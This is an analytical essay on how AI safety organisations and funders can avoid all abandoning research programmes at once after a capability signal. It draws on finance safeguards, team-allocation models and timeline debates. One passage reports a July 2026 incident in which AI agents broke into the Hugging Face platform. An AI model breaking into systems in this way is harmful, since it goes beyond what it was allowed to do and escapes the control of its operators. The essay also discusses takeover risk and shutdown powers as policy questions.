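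The unwritten knowledge in a line of research is harder to preserve than the written record. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser and found that none succeeded using written instructions alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one. Researchers in a theoretical programme probably have similar knowledge, such as which definitions they tried and dropped and why a promising proof fails. They seldom publish it, because journals and funders prefer successes.

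The US nuclear weapons programme lost this kind of knowledge about a material called Fogbank. When officials wanted to make it again in the 2000s, they found that their predecessors had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and that almost everyone who knew it had left. According to *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2009 Government Accountability Office report, this contributed to a delay of at least a year, and the programme spent an extra $69 million. Better records would have helped, but the experience of Collins's laser builders suggests they might not have been enough.

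Teams and trust also decay. Five researchers who have worked together for years know whose intuition to rely on for which problem, and that knowledge is of little use once they work for five different employers. A group that tests AI companies' models needs those companies' trust to get access to unreleased models and internal data. If it closes and starts again two years later with new staff, it may have to earn that trust from scratch. The study of doctoral admissions also suggests that trust is valuable, since a recommendation letter from one trusted person in the field seemed to make up for much of what an applicant lacked.

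### Whether AI agents make it easier to return

AI agents should make some parts of returning to a line of research easier. An agent can update old code, rerun experiments on current models and answer a newcomer's questions about hundreds of papers. But METR's November 2026 tests suggested that models are better at work with checkable answers than at judging what is worth doing.

Nobody seems to have measured whether agents help people revive an abandoned programme. The nearest evidence is a study of AI's effect on science more generally, published in January 2026 by James Evans and colleagues and described in FQxI's *Risky Business*. It covered 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, though productive scientists may simply have been quicker to adopt it. The study also found that AI tools favoured established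 fields over new ideas. Most of the papers predate today's research agents, which can do far more. Still, an abandoned field has little recent data and few worked examples, so it may gain less from AI than a busy one.

Even very good agents would speed up only part of a return. Suppose that reopening a programme takes 24 months: six to rebuild software and repeat old experiments, six to catch up on the literature, and 12 to hire a team and regain access to models. If agents cut the first part by 90% and the second by half, the total becomes

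0.6 + 3 + 12 = 15.6 months

and if they made both parts instantaneous, it would still be 12. This could change quickly if agents became good enough to replace the missing specialists. But a safety organisation would then be relying on AI for the judgement that its former staff used to supply, on questions where mistakes are hard to detect.

### Rebuilding without a discount

When investors abandon a bond, its price falls until someone buys it to profit from the discount. Research has no direct equivalent of that discount to draw people back to an abandoned programme. The first person to return may find easier problems and less competition for grants, but must also persuade a funder that the work is worthwhile when everyone else has left. If they succeed, much of the benefit goes to other people.

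The shortage of specialists does carry over, and it can last much longer than most of the discounts, which lasted months. Suppose a field has 20 specialists, each specialist can train one newcomer every three years, and nobody leaves while the field regrows. If the field shrinks to ten, it needs three years to get back to 20. If it shrinks to five, it needs six years, and if it shrinks to one, about 13.

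Researchers from nearby subjects could speed up the return to an abandoned line of research. Myers cites work by Azoulay and colleagues showing that when a leading scientist dies, people from neighbouring fields often move in, perhaps because they face fewer gatekeepers. In AI safety, mathematicians and computer scientists could enter an abandoned theoretical field. They would bring general skills and new ideas, but if all the former specialists had moved on, the newcomers would have only the specialists' publications to learn from.

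## When moving together is the right response

If a capability signal is true and important, safety organisations should respond to it. They all see it in the same week, so they will probably respond together, and their similar behaviour then shows that they have learned something. If half of them ignored strong evidence, the field would be more varied, but only because many people were doing work they had good reason to stop. Scientists turned to the coronavirus together in 2020, and the treatments and vaccines that followed were worth far more than the papers delayed by the shift.

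The number of organisations that switch doesn't reveal whether they are learning or following one another, but it helps to know how they reached their decisions. Suppose ten organisations each have an 80% chance of switching if their old plan really is out of date, and a 20% chance of switching by mistake if it isn't. If they judge from unrelated evidence and eight of them switch, this result is

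(0.8/0.2)⁸ × (0.2/0.8)² = 4,096

times as likely if the plan is out of date as if it is still good. If all ten follow a single signal with the same accuracy, their joint switch is only four times as likely. Agreement that comes from a shared signal is therefore worth no more than the signal itself. But a factor of four turns even odds into 80%, which is often enough to act on.

Research also has advantages over trading when many people do the same thing. Ten funds that buy the same cheap share compete for the same profit, whereas ten teams that develop a safety method can all use it, as can every AI company. Shared methods also make results easier to build on. If ten teams use the same test, anyone can compare any two teams' results, which gives 45 possible comparisons. If the teams split evenly between two tests, only 20 remain.

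### How far ten teams should move

Suppose ten teams must each prepare for advanced AI to arrive either early or late. If *n* teams prepare for the date that comes, they produce ln(1 + n) units of useful work, where ln is the natural logarithm. The other teams produce nothing. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, since the first team adds 0.69 units and the tenth adds only 0.10. If *p* is the chance of early arrival and *n* teams prepare for it, the average output is

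p × ln(1 + n) + (1 − p) × ln(11 − n)

| Teams on early and late arrival | Average output at even odds | Average output if early arrival has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 7 and 3 | 1.73 | 1.94 |
| 9 and 1 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| 10 and 0 | 1.20 | 1.92 |

If early and late arrival are equally likely, the best split is five teams preparing for each. If new evidence raises the chance of early arrival to 80%, the best split is nine teams on early arrival and one on late. Compared with that split, moving all ten teams to early arrival loses about 3%, and staying at five and five loses about 10%. So when the evidence is good, the field loses about three times as much if nobody moves as it does if everybody moves.

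If the evidence was false and the odds are still even, splitting the teams 9 and 1 loses about 16% compared with splitting them 5 and 5, while 10 and 0 loses about 33%. The last team's move does as much damage as the previous four combined, because it leaves nobody preparing for late arrival.

A field that doubts the evidence can move part of the way. If the evidence is as likely to be false as true, the chance of early arrival is 65%, halfway between 50% and 80%, and the best split of the ten teams is seven and three. That split also comes within about 3% of the best result whether the chance turns out to be 50% or 80%. Moving all ten teams is best only if the chance of early arrival is above about 88%.

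### When a small effort achieves nothing

These results depend on diminishing returns, which some work doesn't have. A bill that falls one vote short changes nothing, and half the computing power for a large experiment may not produce half a result. Suppose that fewer than six teams preparing for the same date achieve nothing, while six or more produce ln(1 + n) as before. The 5 and 5 split then produces nothing, whichever date turns out to be right. With ten teams, only one date can have enough, so any work on the other is wasted. All ten should choose the same date, even if both dates are equally likely, in which case they produce 1.20 on average. False evidence does no harm in this case, because the field had to choose one date anyway.

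Two more teams would change the answer. With twelve teams and even odds, splitting them 6 and 6 produces 1.95 on average, while a 12 and 0 split produces only 1.28. If early arrival has an 80% chance, having all twelve prepare for it is slightly better than the even split, at 2.05. Anyone who wants a field to concentrate therefore needs to know roughly how large an effort has to be and how many such efforts the field could support.

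Safety researchers argued about returns to scale in 2022. One side held that a single researcher may reasonably work on whatever looks best, but that a whole field should diversify, as investors do. It gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Many early safety researchers had concentrated on it because it seemed more general, and the field had been slow to study other kinds of deep learning.

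A critic replied that the comparison with investors was mistaken. Investors will accept a lower average return in exchange for smaller swings, but safety researchers want the largest possible reduction in the chance of catastrophe, so their choice depends on how much each extra person adds. The critic expected each extra person to add more at first, because research is very hard to do alone, and less later, but could not tell which stage a field as small as AI safety had reached. If alignment work reduces risk only when it is fully mature, and getting it there is very hard, everyone should work on the path most likely to succeed. The critic still thought that a varied portfolio was probably right, partly because it shows which approaches work.

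The critic was right that reducing swings in results is a poor reason for variety here, but the ten-team example compares only average results. A split of 9 and 1 still beats 10 and 0 because the first team on a neglected problem adds so much. The example of reinforcement learning also needs qualifying. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts it among the four drivers of recent progress, so the early researchers may have been right about its importance and wrong about when it would matter.

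### Crowding that steadies a market

Crowding can make even a market more stable. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018) simulated 50 funds that used borrowed money to invest in up to 50 assets. In each run, a seller dumped enough of one asset to crash its price. Funds that broke their leverage limits then had to sell, which could crash other assets and ruin other funds. Paulin and colleagues varied how many assets each fund held and how strongly the funds preferred the same ones, and ran each setting 100 times.

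Paulin and colleagues found that crowding generally made a chain of failures more likely when funds had leverage of 1.5 or 2. The same was true at leverage of 3 if each fund held only one asset. But when funds with leverage of 3 held many assets, crowding made a chain of failures less likely. These funds had put their largest investments into the same assets, so they held little of the others and lost little when one of those crashed. The benefit disappeared when every fund had to divide its money equally.

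The protection was far from complete, because crashes in neglected assets still often ruined the funds. It also depended on which asset crashed first. The simulation chose that asset at random, so it was often one that few funds cared about. Crowding could similarly protect AI safety organisations if a new result undermined a programme that few of them relied on, but it would make the damage worse if the result undermined the favourite programme.

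### Planning for a wide range of dates

In an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, Ord argues for planning across many possible arrival dates. Ord's first reason is that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow forecast. Anyone who held one would have to believe that hardly any of the others could be seeing things more clearly. Ord's own 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100. Even Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, had a range at the time from 2027 to beyond 2050 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

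If AI arrives late, it will also arrive in a different world. By 2035 some of today's leading AI companies may have failed, China may be making its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Plans that depend on today's companies and politicians would lose much of their value. The safety community might also have lost influence if the public remembered it for predicting a disaster that hadn't come.

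Slow projects have more time to grow in that world. Ord recalls that AI governance was a new field that one researcher was trying to found about ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he concedes that the risk of AI arriving too soon could wipe out a fifth, or even half, of the expected value of a project lasting five years. But he thinks some such projects would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives. If *c* is the chance that AI arrives first and makes a project worthless, the project is still the better choice when its value, if finished in time, is more than

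1 / (1 − c)

times that of the best quick project. The threshold is 1.25 when *c* is 20%, 2 when it is 50% and 10 when it is 90%. A very promising slow project can therefore survive quite alarming forecasts, though most projects are not ten times better than the alternatives. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should keep it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

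A research project may also be worth something if AI arrives before it is finished. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems could take over research that people had only begun, and that people could direct those systems better if they already understood the subject. This applies particularly to agent foundations, which has few immediate uses. The argument depends on researchers having AI they can trust with such work, which is one of the goals of safety research.

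### Why early arrival may deserve more weight

Ord agrees that work on early arrival has special advantages, because it is more concrete and more neglected and covers the period when society is least prepared. A commenter on the Forethought essay thought these advantages should lead most people to focus on short timelines. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and expected those early scenarios to be riskier and easier to plan for because less would have changed.

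In the ten-team example, raising the value of work done for early arrival shifts the best split in the same way as raising the probability of early arrival. If early arrival has a one-third chance but each unit of work matters twice as much in that case, the two dates deserve equal weight, and the best split is five teams on each. If each unit matters eight times as much, the best split is nine teams on early arrival and one on late. Two people who agree about when AI will arrive could therefore recommend very different splits because they disagree about how much the work matters in each case.

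The reader also expected work on early arrival to remain useful if AI came late, more than the other way round. The best split of teams depends heavily on this difference. Suppose that each team preparing for early arrival is worth half a team if AI comes late, while teams preparing for late arrival contribute nothing if it comes early. All ten teams should then prepare for early arrival, even if early and late arrival are equally likely. If each early-arrival team is worth only a fifth of a team when AI comes late, the best split is 6 for early arrival and 4 for late. If work carries over equally well in both directions, as *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* might suggest for some theory, the best split is again 5 and 5.

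Another argument for urgency is that preparations for AI arriving early have to happen now, while there will still be time to prepare for a late arrival if AI doesn't come early. This holds for a report that takes six months, but not for training a generation of researchers or building an international institution, because those take many years of steps that have to be done in order.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early scenarios deserve the extra weight. It considers full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and defines leverage as the impact a strategy would have if that scenario came about. For work that aims to stop AI from taking over,

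impact = reduction in the chance of a takeover × value of the future without a takeover

People who argue about leverage often consider only the first part. The second may differ too, since a world that avoids an AI takeover can still go badly in other ways. Two researchers estimated this value separately by multiplying four probabilities, each assuming the world has avoided the failures above it in the table.

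| Chance of | First researcher, 2027 | First researcher, 2035 | Second researcher, 2027 | Second researcher, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Avoiding failures to improve or reconcile values | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
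| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The future is worth more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027, by 29% on the first researcher's figures and 54% on the second's. Leaving aside which date is more likely, people should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of a takeover by that much more in the earlier scenario. Both gave 2045 a lower value than 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

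The researchers disagree about the value by a factor of four or more, and they describe many of the inputs as guesses. They also think that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the earliest date first. Their estimates are too weak to rank the dates, but they show that high risk in early scenarios isn't enough to determine which date should come first.

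Forethought reaches different conclusions for different people about which AI timelines to focus on. Experienced researchers and policy staff who can start immediately probably have most leverage if AI comes early. Funders may do better to concentrate on dates closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well until there are enough trained people to use them. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, with many more projects to fund. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover may have most leverage if AI takes more than ten years. So even if everyone believes the same signal, some people may have good reason to stay where they are.

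### The urgent case after METR's report

The call to prepare for early arrival is older than METR's report. *What's the short timeline plan?* argued that AI companies should publish detailed plans so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. It assumed that researchers would have to work with roughly the techniques they already had.

By November 2026, some people thought there was hardly any time left. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano's estimate of about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jurkovic thinks that in many scenarios the world can avoid catastrophe only by pausing or sharply slowing AI development within six to twelve months.

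Jurkovic thinks that most nontechnical people in AI safety are doing work that will produce results too late, and that they should probably press AI companies or the California government for a pause or slowdown instead. Jurkovic would have them turn to Congress or the president if there is an incident about ten times as serious as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Under this plan, technical researchers outside the companies would mostly measure AI progress and look for evidence of danger, while some people would continue to work on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives anyway.

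A good argument for joining forces on such a campaign is that a company or legislature may do nothing until the pressure on it is strong enough. But Jurkovic's plan spreads people across several targets and keeps some alignment work as a backup. Christiano's forecast also leaves a two-thirds chance that superintelligence takes more than a year, so a project that needs two or three years could still be finished in time.

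Other people drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Hashim and colleagues describe members of the safety community who have given up on policy because they think governments are too slow, and call this premature. A report commissioned by California's governor recommends that the state be able to limit automated AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect has promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January. If people who could help with this leave policy just as the opportunity appears, they will have made a bad decision based on a true signal about AI progress.

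### What decides a particular case

The quality of the signal matters most when a move is large. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. An organisation that had dismissed signs of rapid progress as hype would have done badly.

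Todd's comparison is a reason to take such signs seriously, but it is also an example of nearly everyone making the same mistake. A good record of forecasting recent progress also doesn't guarantee a good forecast of a more distant milestone. One such milestone is automated coding, which Kokotajlo and colleagues define as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work, and no current benchmark measures this directly.

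Organisations also need to consider whether they could reverse the decision. In the ten-team example, moving to 9 and 1 on false evidence reduces output by 16% if the teams never return, but by about 4% if they return after a quarter of the period and output builds up evenly. A policy analyst who spends six months on California's proposals can probably go back to other work, while a theory group that closes may take years to rebuild. An organisation can often limit the damage by moving new recruits and uncommitted money first. But waiting can be irreversible too. If Jurkovic is right about the next year, a campaign that starts in 2028 will be too late.

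Returns to scale determine how many organisations should follow the first ones. Suppose the chance of early arrival really is 80% and the ten teams start evenly split. Each team that switches to early arrival changes the field's average output as follows.

| Switch | New split | Change in average output |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 and 4 | +0.087 |
| Second | 7 and 3 | +0.062 |
| Third | 8 and 2 | +0.037 |
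| Fourth | 9 and 1 | +0.003 |
| Fifth | 10 and 0 | −0.062 |

The same evidence clearly justifies the first three switches and barely justifies the fourth. It doesn't justify the fifth, which would lose as much as the second gained. If a group of fewer than six teams could achieve nothing, every switch would help. But when returns diminish, an organisation needs to know how many others have already moved or are about to.

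Nobody has a reliable count, and people in the field have very different impressions. Mowshowitz found many sceptics among the responses to METR's report, so the movement was far from unanimous. Another reader of the Forethought essay doubted Ord's impression that the field was already hedging strongly against the early arrival of advanced AI, and wanted more people to work on delaying it. By the end of October, Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, thought that "the pendulum has swung too far" towards a global pause. The backup plan was for leading companies to pause for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allowed, and spend that time on alignment research. Alexander worried that some people would now sacrifice this plan for a tiny improvement in the chance of a global pause, or for none. If so, the next person to join the campaign might do more good by working on the backup plan.

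## Safeguards used in finance and whether they suit research

Regulators, lenders and fund managers have tried many ways to stop one investor's trouble from spreading to others. Research funders already use a few similar measures. The rest would be new to AI safety, and the argument for them is only by analogy with finance. Most of them slow someone's work, which could be a serious drawback if AI changes a great deal within a year.

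### Buffers and multi-year grants

A buffer is cash, or assets that lenders accept as collateral, which an investor keeps so that a loss does not force a sale. In 2022, many British pension schemes used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to hold British government bonds (gilts). When gilt prices fell that year, lenders demanded more collateral, and LDI and pension funds sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks. Regulators then told LDI funds to keep enough collateral to survive a rise in gilt yields of about 2.5 percentage points.

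The Bank of England (2024) later simulated a similar shock with about 50 financial firms. In the scenario, gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in 2022, but firms other than banks sold only about £4.7 billion of gilts. Larger buffers were one reason. LDI funds had also cut their borrowing and shrunk by more than half, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the buffers.

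In the exercise, the buffers absorbed the first shock, but refilling them put pressure on other markets, especially corporate bonds. Once the LDI funds had used part of their buffers, they asked pension schemes for about £16.5 billion to refill them, and would have cut their positions if the money had not come within about a week. The schemes raised most of it by selling assets, often with little regard to price.

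A research group can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand when it may spend its reserves and how slowly it will rebuild them. Suppose a group with costs of $5 million a year and $5 million in reserve loses a funder that gave it $2 million a year. If the group may spend the reserve, it can continue its whole programme for two and a half years. If its board requires it to keep a year's costs in reserve, it must immediately cut $2 million a year of work, just as it would with no reserve.

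Reserves also tie up money. Ten groups that each spend $5 million a year would need $50 million in total to hold a year's costs, and money saved for 2029 will have achieved little if powerful AI arrives in 2027. A shared reserve could be smaller. If each group has a 10% chance of losing all its funding in a given year, independently of the others, $15 million would cover every group's losses in about 99% of years. But groups that rely on the same funder could all need the money together, and a reserve invested in AI shares might lose value in the same month.

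Multi-year grants and reserves depend least on the analogy with finance, because funders already make such grants and many nonprofits already keep reserves. These measures protect a group from having to abandon work for lack of money, but not from its own mistakes. A group with three years of unrestricted money can still drop its theory programme the day after a new forecast. That freedom is valuable when AI is advancing quickly. A funder who wants the theory work to continue has to restrict the grant to it and accept that some of the money may pay for outdated work.

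Aldridge and Krawciw also conclude from the near-collapse of the Situational Awareness fund that the person who approves an investment idea should not also approve the borrowing behind it. A safety organisation could similarly let its research director propose a new programme but have someone else decide how many permanent salaries it could safely add.

### Notice before a funder leaves

Money market funds hold short-term debt and usually let investors withdraw on any working day. Under American rules from 2014, a fund could suspend withdrawals if assets it could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of its total assets. Regulators meant this "gate" to give investors time to calm down. According to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Adopts Further Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023), the prospect of a gate instead led investors to rush to withdraw in March 2020 before funds could impose one. The threshold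 probably affected managers too, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses SEC Amendments to Rules Governing Money Market Funds* (2023) describes an incentive to sell hard-to-trade assets at poor prices to stay above it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission abolished the gates in 2023. Its chair, Gensler (2023), said they might have encouraged runs. The new rules require larger buffers and make certain institutional funds charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of the fund in a day, unless the cost of meeting them is trivial (Davis Polk, *SEC adopts money market fund reforms*). The fee makes investors who leave pay costs that would otherwise fall on those who stay.

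A waiting period that always applies gives nobody a reason to rush. Hedge fund investors can often withdraw only at fixed times, such as once a quarter, and the hedge funds in the Bank of England's exercise faced little pressure from withdrawals.

A research funder could promise a group twelve months' notice before ending its support. A rule that barred funders from leaving once a group's reserves fell below three months of spending would repeat the mistake of the gates, because nervous funders would leave when reserves reached four months. Some foundations already make a final "exit grant" to groups they are about to drop, which works a little like the fee on withdrawals. A standard notice period for all established grantees would go further, though this proposal is based on an analogy with finance.

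A funder that must give twelve months' notice before ending a grant of $2 million a year could spend $2 million on work it no longer wants. Funders that can't end grants quickly may also be less willing to fund new groups, so new groups should probably get shorter notice. When AI is advancing quickly, the funder and the group could agree to use the notice period for more urgent work than they had planned. A promise of notice doesn't protect the group if the funder goes bankrupt, as FTX did.

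### A pause before changing strategy

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, called circuit breakers, in 1988, after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. A halt gives investors time to find out what is happening before they sell.

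China tried a stricter version in January 2016. If an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and at 7% it stopped for the day. According to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* (2016), the first halt on 4 January began at 1:12 p.m., and the market closed for the day at 1:33, six minutes after trading had resumed. On 7 January the market was open for only about 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that night. According to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), investors and analysts thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. The regulator denied that the halts were the main cause of the market's fall, but accepted that they had done more harm than good.

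*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how the prospect of a trading halt can make one more likely. Nobody can sell during a halt, so investors who fear getting stuck sell as it approaches. Their selling lowers prices and brings the halt closer. Traders call this the magnet effect. In data on US share futures from 2013 to 2020, prices swung more widely as the market neared the threshold for a halt, which fits the model. Bad news could produce some of this pattern by itself, since it lowers prices and makes them less stable.

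Evidence from March 2020, when the US market halted four times in ten days, suggests the opposite. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back just before the halts and that selling eased afterward. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) also concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. Exchanges run the halts, so they had an interest in both studies. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market opening, which left little time for a rush beforehand. The halts may have made trading more orderly, but the market still closed more than 7% down on each of those three days.

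In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Chen recommends setting thresholds well outside a market's ordinary movements. Chen also advises regulators to look for signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on prices alone.

A safety organisation could wait 30 days between a provisional decision to close a major programme and the final one. During that time, someone would argue for keeping the programme, an outsider would check the evidence, and the director would ask other groups about their plans. The waiting period should begin with the organisation's own decision. If a field-wide rule instead froze all changes whenever AI time horizons passed a certain level, directors might hurry to reorganise just before a freeze began.

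Even a short review delays good decisions. Suppose that a mistaken closure costs 24 months of rebuilding, that a review catches half of such mistakes, and that it delays a correct closure by one month. If *q* is the chance that the closure is a mistake, the review is worthwhile when

½ × 24q > 1 − q

or when *q* is above about 8%. A six-month review that caught no more mistakes would need *q* to be above 33%. If powerful AI is only a year away, a mistaken closure can cost at most 12 months, and the two thresholds rise to 14% and 50%. A month's review is therefore often worth having even when time is short, but a six-month one rarely is.

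### A confidential register of plans

Regulators require some investors to report their positions, partly to find out who might sell together. The information is often incomplete or late. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes a rise in French government bond yields partly to hedge funds reducing their borrowing, but it relies on market intelligence for this. Positions also change quickly. In October 2023, hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market, where loans are short-term and secured on UK government bonds. A year later they were net borrowers of around £50 billion.

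Benhamou and colleagues propose charging investors for overlap. In their model of ten funds, each fund would pay a charge on every unit it held, equal to *L* multiplied by the other funds' total holdings. At the best level of 0.333 units each, the charge is

0.1 × 9 × 0.333 ≈ 0.3

against a promised return of 1. Each fund would then choose the best level of its own accord, and a fund whose trade nobody shared would pay nothing. Benhamou and colleagues also tested a cruder penalty on a momentum strategy, using prices from 2012 to 2026. The strategy's largest loss fell from 23.6% to 14.1%, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include no improvement. They had to infer crowding from returns because they lacked data on holdings.

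Grantmakers already apply a rough version of this charge when they favour neglected areas. But they mostly see what groups are doing now, and they need to know what groups plan to do next. Each organisation could report to a confidential register every quarter how many people it has on each kind of work and how many it expects to have in six months. The register's keeper would publish only the totals. If the totals showed 40 people working on theory now and 12 expected in six months, a group planning to leave might stay, or a funder might offer to pay it to stay.

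The register might require one salaried employee and a few hours of each organisation's time. It would have to be voluntary, but it could still work. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that 17 asset managers joined the Bank of England's latest system-wide exercise even though the Bank does not regulate them.

Disclosure could also increase copying. A group that learns 28 of 40 theorists are leaving may assume the theorists know something it doesn't and follow them. The keeper should publish reasons along with the totals, so that readers can tell when many departures rest on a single forecast. A leak would be worse, because researchers who hear that their programme might close will look for other jobs, and their leaving could then force it to close. The keeper should probably not be a funder, since groups would be tempted to report whatever plans might win them a grant.

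### Rehearsing a jump in AI capability

An ordinary stress test checks whether a bank would survive a given shock. The Bank of England asked banks, insurers, pension schemes and funds what they would do in a two-week crisis, then examined what would happen if they all acted that way. In the second round, the Bank made the scenario worse to reflect their combined actions and asked how their plans would change.

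The exercise showed that firms' plans could not all work. More than half of the fund managers thought they could raise urgent cash through extra repo, but for over a third of these managers, every participating bank would have refused at least one of their funds. The banks were sensibly limiting their risk, but neither side knew enough about the other. Firms also wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of high-quality sterling corporate bonds, while banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion.

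The Bank is now running a second exercise on private markets, with a final report due in early 2027. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next exercise. Officials worry that AI trading agents might all respond to a crisis the same way.

AI safety researchers already run role-playing exercises about AI crises, often with participants playing governments or AI companies. An exercise that copied the Bank's method would instead ask each organisation what it would do itself. Suppose an AI company announces a model that can do most of its researchers' work. A second company matches it the following week, and in the third week AI shares fall sharply and a large funder pauses new grants. Twenty safety organisations and funders would privately describe what they would do over the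 next three months, and the organisers would compare the answers. The figures in this table are invented.

| | What participants expect | What their combined plans allow |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency grants | $90 million | $30 million |
| New engineers for testing AI models | 60 | 15 |
| Groups with early access to the new model | 12 | 3 |
| Theorists still at work after three months | 25 | 4 |

The organisers would show everyone the results and ask again. Funders might agree on who pays for what, and one theory group might decide to stay. In another version, evaluators could withdraw the original result after six weeks to see which decisions participants could still undo.

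Planning for a crisis is probably easier than improvising during one. Paulin and colleagues' simulations suggest that precautions taken before a market crash may work better than reactions during it. A research crisis would develop more slowly than a market crash, but safety organisations still could not train specialists or negotiate access to models in a week.

The Bank's first exercise took 17 months from launch to final report. If AI time horizons double every four months, the horizons would grow about 19-fold in that time, so safety organisations would need to finish a similar exercise in a few weeks. Twenty organisations could each send two people for five days, a total of 200 working days, or roughly one person's work for a year. The answers would only be a guide, since people may act differently in a real crisis. The Bank expected, for example, that banks might be more cautious about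 buying bonds than they had indicated.

Organisations that rehearse the same scenario may also all prepare for the wrong one. In the Bank's exercise, many firms based their estimates of one type of margin call on recent crises. The typical estimate was nine times that of the clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and make these calls. Several people should therefore write different scenarios, including one in which AI progress slows. The organisers should point out conflicts between plans but not tell anyone which programme to choose, because one bad judgement by the organisers could misdirect every organisation.

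### Different dates and different thresholds

Organisations can also avoid moving all at once by reviewing their strategies on different dates. Suppose ten organisations would each follow a new capability signal at their next review. The signal is false, and a correction appears just after the sixth week.

| Timing of reviews | Organisations that switch before the correction | Average delay if the signal is true |
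|---|---|---|
| All immediately | 10 | None |
| One a week | 6 | 5.5 weeks |
| One every two weeks | 3 | 11 weeks |
| One every five weeks | 1 | 27.5 weeks |

Reviews five weeks apart give the best protection, but if the signal is true, time horizons would almost triple during the average delay. With reviews two weeks apart, the horizons would grow by about 55%. Later reviewers can also learn from what happened to the first organisations that switched, as long as they don't simply copy them.

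In an emergency, all ten organisations would want to bring their reviews forward, which would defeat the purpose. Two or three with easily reversible work could agree to respond immediately while the others kept to their dates. If the evidence suggested that powerful AI was only months away, the others might be right to break the schedule.

Staggered dates only delay the switches. To stop everyone from switching in the end, organisations need different thresholds for acting. In the earlier example of ten teams, five prepare for early arrival and five for late arrival, and each extra team adds less than the last. If *n* teams already prepare for early arrival and its probability is *p*, one more team should join them when

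p × ln((n + 2)/(n + 1)) > (1 − p) × ln((11 − n)/(10 − n))

For the five teams preparing for late arrival, this gives thresholds of 54%, 63%, 71%, 79% and 88%. If each team adopts a different one, the field reaches the best split for any forecast above 50% without further coordination. A rise in the forecast from 68% to 72% would then move one team, whereas it would move all five if they shared a threshold of 70%.

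The team whose expertise would be hardest to replace should take the 88% threshold. It may have to continue when most of its colleagues think its work is out of date, and its staff and funder need to accept this in advance. Different thresholds don't protect against a very large error in a shared forecast, since a false reading of 90% would still exceed every team's threshold. Different thresholds would also harm work in which small efforts achieve nothing.

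Funders already work on different schedules. Manifund, an online funding platform, can make grants within days and lets several people choose grants independently. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, plans four rounds a year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes months to decide. These funders did not set their schedules to prevent correlated switching, and Coefficient Giving is so much larger that its timing probably matters more than all of theirs.

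### Paying a group to stay

Central banks can lend in a crisis when private lenders will not. After the 2022 turmoil in the market for gilts (UK government bonds), the Bank of England prepared a facility to lend directly to some pension funds, insurers and liability-driven investment funds if that market stopped working properly. A research funder could similarly pay a small group to continue work that others had abandoned. The NIH's invitations for research on neglected topics are the closest existing equivalent, though they mostly fill gaps that have already appeared.

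Such a group might have ten people, each looking after one or two lines of research. They would keep old software working, interview researchers before they left, train newcomers and do some new work. At $250,000 a person, including overheads, this would cost $2.5 million a year, about 0.14% of the philanthropic funding expected for AI safety in 2026. In the earlier example of a field with 20 specialists, the field would regrow in less than half the time if five of them were kept instead of one.

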